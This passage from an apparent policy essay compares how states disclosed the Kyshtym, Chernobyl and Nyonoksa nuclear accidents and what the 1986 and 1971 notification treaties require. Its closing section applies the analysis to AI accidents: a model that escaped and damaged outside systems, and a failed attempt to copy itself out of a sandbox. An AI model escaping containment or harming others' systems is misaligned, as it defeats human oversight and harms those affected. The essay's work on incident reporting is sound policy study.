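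The Soviet motives were also mixed. The plant made material for nuclear weapons, and the closed city beside it did not appear on maps until 1989, so secrecy towards the United States is a plausible reason for the silence of 1957. That reason explains much less of the silence after 1977, when anyone could read the CIA's reports. By then, officials may have been avoiding embarrassment or following old secrecy rules. When American regulators asked about the accident during a visit, their hosts said, perhaps truthfully, that they knew nothing about it and dealt only with peaceful power stations.

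Kyshtym shows that L can be small even when the rival knows. The released reports contain no sign that the United States used the accident against the Soviet Union, though the withheld reports might. Under the decision rule, a Soviet government that cared little about the people under the cloud, who suffered most of the harm, had reason to stay silent.

### Chernobyl: two days of secrecy

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. With an immediate warning, neighbouring countries could have started testing food and told people how to limit their exposure. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after Sweden had detected the radiation.

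Technicians at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant noticed unusual readings at 9 that morning, according to Greenwald's *Deadly Meltdown* (1986). The plant evacuated about 600 workers because the Swedes thought the leak might be their own. RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* recounts that Finland and Norway also detected higher radiation that day. A short notice from Moscow would have spared Forsmark the evacuation and given all three countries a two-day head start.

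The United States learned of the Chernobyl accident almost as soon as the Soviet Union's neighbours did. The Reagan Library (1986) holds a file of American diplomatic cables on the accident that begins on 28 April. With a radioactive cloud over Scandinavia, L was close to C, so even slight concern for the neighbours should have justified a warning.

C was probably small anyway, because a military rival learns less from a civilian power station than from a weapons plant. The most damaging fact was that the reactor's design was at fault as well as its staff. Soviet leaders knew this by July 1986, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*. Publishing it would have embarrassed the government and cast doubt on its other reactors of the same type, but would hardly have helped an attacker.

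Secrecy towards the United States is therefore a weak explanation for the delay. The evidence of domestic motives is better in East Germany, a Soviet ally. Its secret police, the Stasi, worried about the economic damage as people stopped buying produce and children refused milk at school. The Miami Herald describes an attempt to tire the public out with conflicting information. In Moscow, confusion as well as concealment may explain the delay. The full Politburo, the Soviet leadership, first discussed the accident on 28 April, according to RNA News' *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*. That was also the day of the Swedish alarm, so nobody can be sure when Moscow would have spoken without it.

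The delay may also have made later Soviet statements harder to believe. Moscow said that two people had died. According to UNIAN, an American memo reported that the whole intelligence community considered this figure "preposterous". But only two workers had died by then, and most of the other early deaths came over the following weeks. If a state doesn't speak first, its rival may assume something worse than the truth, which can raise L instead of lowering it.

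Radio Liberty, a station funded by the rival United States, gave some Soviet listeners detailed advice on how to protect themselves. The delay had left these people less well informed than the governments from which Moscow might have wanted to hide the news.

### Nyonoksa: an admitted accident with missing data

On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian rocket test on the White Sea, near the village of Nyonoksa, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Officials said the test involved "isotope power sources" (The Moscow Times, 2019). Many outside experts suspected that the rocket was a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

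Russia could not hide that something had exploded. On 10 August the CTBTO, the body that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, said four of its stations had detected an event that matched the explosion. Russian officials also acknowledged a release of radioactive particles. The device remained secret. A reactor releases different particles than a battery powered by a decaying isotope does, so measurements of the air could reveal which kind of device Russia had been testing.

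The CTBTO relies on its member states to run the stations on their territory. The two Russian particle detectors nearest the explosion, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and Russia blamed "communication and network issues", according to The Independent. Two more, in Siberia, stopped after 13 August. By the count in Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), that left three of the seven detectors in Russia sending data.

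The stations are unlikely to have failed by coincidence. If each had a 2% chance of failing independently in those weeks, the chance that at least four of the seven would fail is about 1 in 190,000. But a fault in a shared network could have silenced several stations together, so the low odds do not prove that Russia cut them off. DW quotes Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the James Martin Center, who thought that Russia did not want others to learn about the release and that the stations were probably still recording.

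If Russia was trying to hide the type of device, it gained little time. At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August (*Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*, The Moscow Times, 2019). On 26 August, a University of Vienna scientist noted in a running record (2019) that newly reported isotopes indicated a reactor accident. The gap in the data had also drawn attention to the release. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) describes fears that Russia had shut down the sensors to keep information from outsiders.

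Still, knowing that a device contains a reactor is very different from knowing how to build or defeat it. Russia's L was therefore probably well below the C of a full technical report, and Russia had reason to withhold one.

This does not explain why, according to doctors, nobody warned them that their patients were victims of a nuclear accident. With a warning, they could have protected themselves without knowing anything about the engine. Officials may have feared that hospital staff would identify the isotopes and talk about them, or wanted to avoid alarm at home, and either motive fits what happened.

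### What states have agreed to report

The delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident led to a treaty within five months. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter to another state's safety. This duty covers only accidents involving listed facilities and activities, which include reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and certain uses of isotopes, but not nuclear weapons. For all other nuclear accidents, Article 3 provides only that states "may notify".

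The information the state must provide is mostly what other countries need to protect themselves. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, describe the release and the weather, and predict how the release will develop. It must disclose the cause only as far as it is relevant to the material crossing borders. The state can notify its neighbours directly or through the IAEA, but it must notify the IAEA in both cases. The IAEA then tells all its members, usually including the rival, that there has been an accident. The state can supply the fuller information in confidence.

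An earlier agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union addressed the danger that one would mistake the other's accident for an attack. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each country to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each country must act to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted, but it decides for itself whether to send a message.

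| Accident | Duty under the terms of the 1986 Convention | Duty under the terms of the 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | None if the danger stayed inside the Soviet Union | No duty to notify |
| Chernobyl | Notify | No duty to notify |
| Nyonoksa | Notify only if a listed activity caused a release that could endanger another state | Avoid misinterpretation; a message is optional |

Kyshtym, one of the worst nuclear accidents of the century, happened before either treaty existed. Even so, neither treaty would require a country to warn others of a similar accident if the wind kept the fallout within the country's borders.

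In both treaties, states accepted a firm duty to report accidents where silence would have been of little use. A cloud that endangers a neighbour will probably set off the neighbour's detectors, and a nuclear detonation that looks like an attack may provoke retaliation, so L is high in both cases. These accidents also do the most harm to others, so we cannot tell from the treaties whether states accepted the duty because they expected detection or because they were concerned for the victims. Still, the treaties suggest that governments will resist a duty to report accidents they expect to be able to keep secret.

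### How an AI accident would come to light

Sweden can measure fallout from a nuclear accident abroad without anyone's permission, but an AI accident sends nothing across a border unless the model reaches other people's computers. There also appears to be no sensor network for AI accidents comparable to the one the CTBTO uses to detect nuclear tests.

| | Radioactive release | AI model that reaches outside systems | AI accident inside a laboratory |
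|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | Particles in the air | Damage and records on victims' computers | None |
| Who can discover it | Any country downwind with detectors | The victims | Someone with a leak or a spy |
| What the evidence shows | The type of source and, with wind data, its rough location | What the intruder did, but perhaps not whose model it was | Whatever the leaker or spy had access to |
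| What the state can withhold | Data from its own stations | The laboratory's records | Almost everything |

An escaped model is most like Chernobyl because people outside the state's control hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Hugging Face could not name the developer at first, much as the Swedes first suspected their own plant after Chernobyl. L would rise quickly once a victim or the rival traced the model to its source, so a state can expect to keep the secret only briefly.

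An accident that stays inside a laboratory leaves the rival far less evidence. At Kyshtym, thousands of people saw closed shops, burned villages or warning signs, and some of them later talked. If a model tried to copy itself out of a sandbox and failed, perhaps 20 engineers would know. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of letting the rival find out. With 20 people, the chance of discovery is 33%, below the 40% at which the state in the base case should announce. With 26 people it is 41%, and with 200 it is 98%. The number who know tends to grow as lawyers, managers and officials become involved.

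Spies could make L much higher than this. If spying on AI companies is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a spy inside the laboratory's network might read the same records as the engineers. That would be a worse leak for the state than Kyshtym, where the CIA had rumours of an explosion but no account of how it happened. A rival with the records would have the usable details, which would bring L close to C while the neighbours still knew nothing.

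Silence may succeed even if the rival learns everything a month later, as long as the laboratory has fixed the weakness by then. A laboratory can quickly change a shared password, for example, whereas the Soviet Union could not move a plutonium plant.

The rival might also choose not to publicise what it learns. American officials in 1978 did not want an argument about waste tanks, and a government with its own AI laboratories might likewise avoid one about sandboxes. The rival's silence would spare the announcing state some embarrassment, but it would not prevent a covert attack, and the neighbours would get no warning from either side.

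A treaty on AI accidents based on the 1986 Convention would cover the invented accident, because the model damaged systems in other countries. It would let the state decide whether to report a contained escape attempt, although other laboratories could learn from the attempt before one of their own models escaped.
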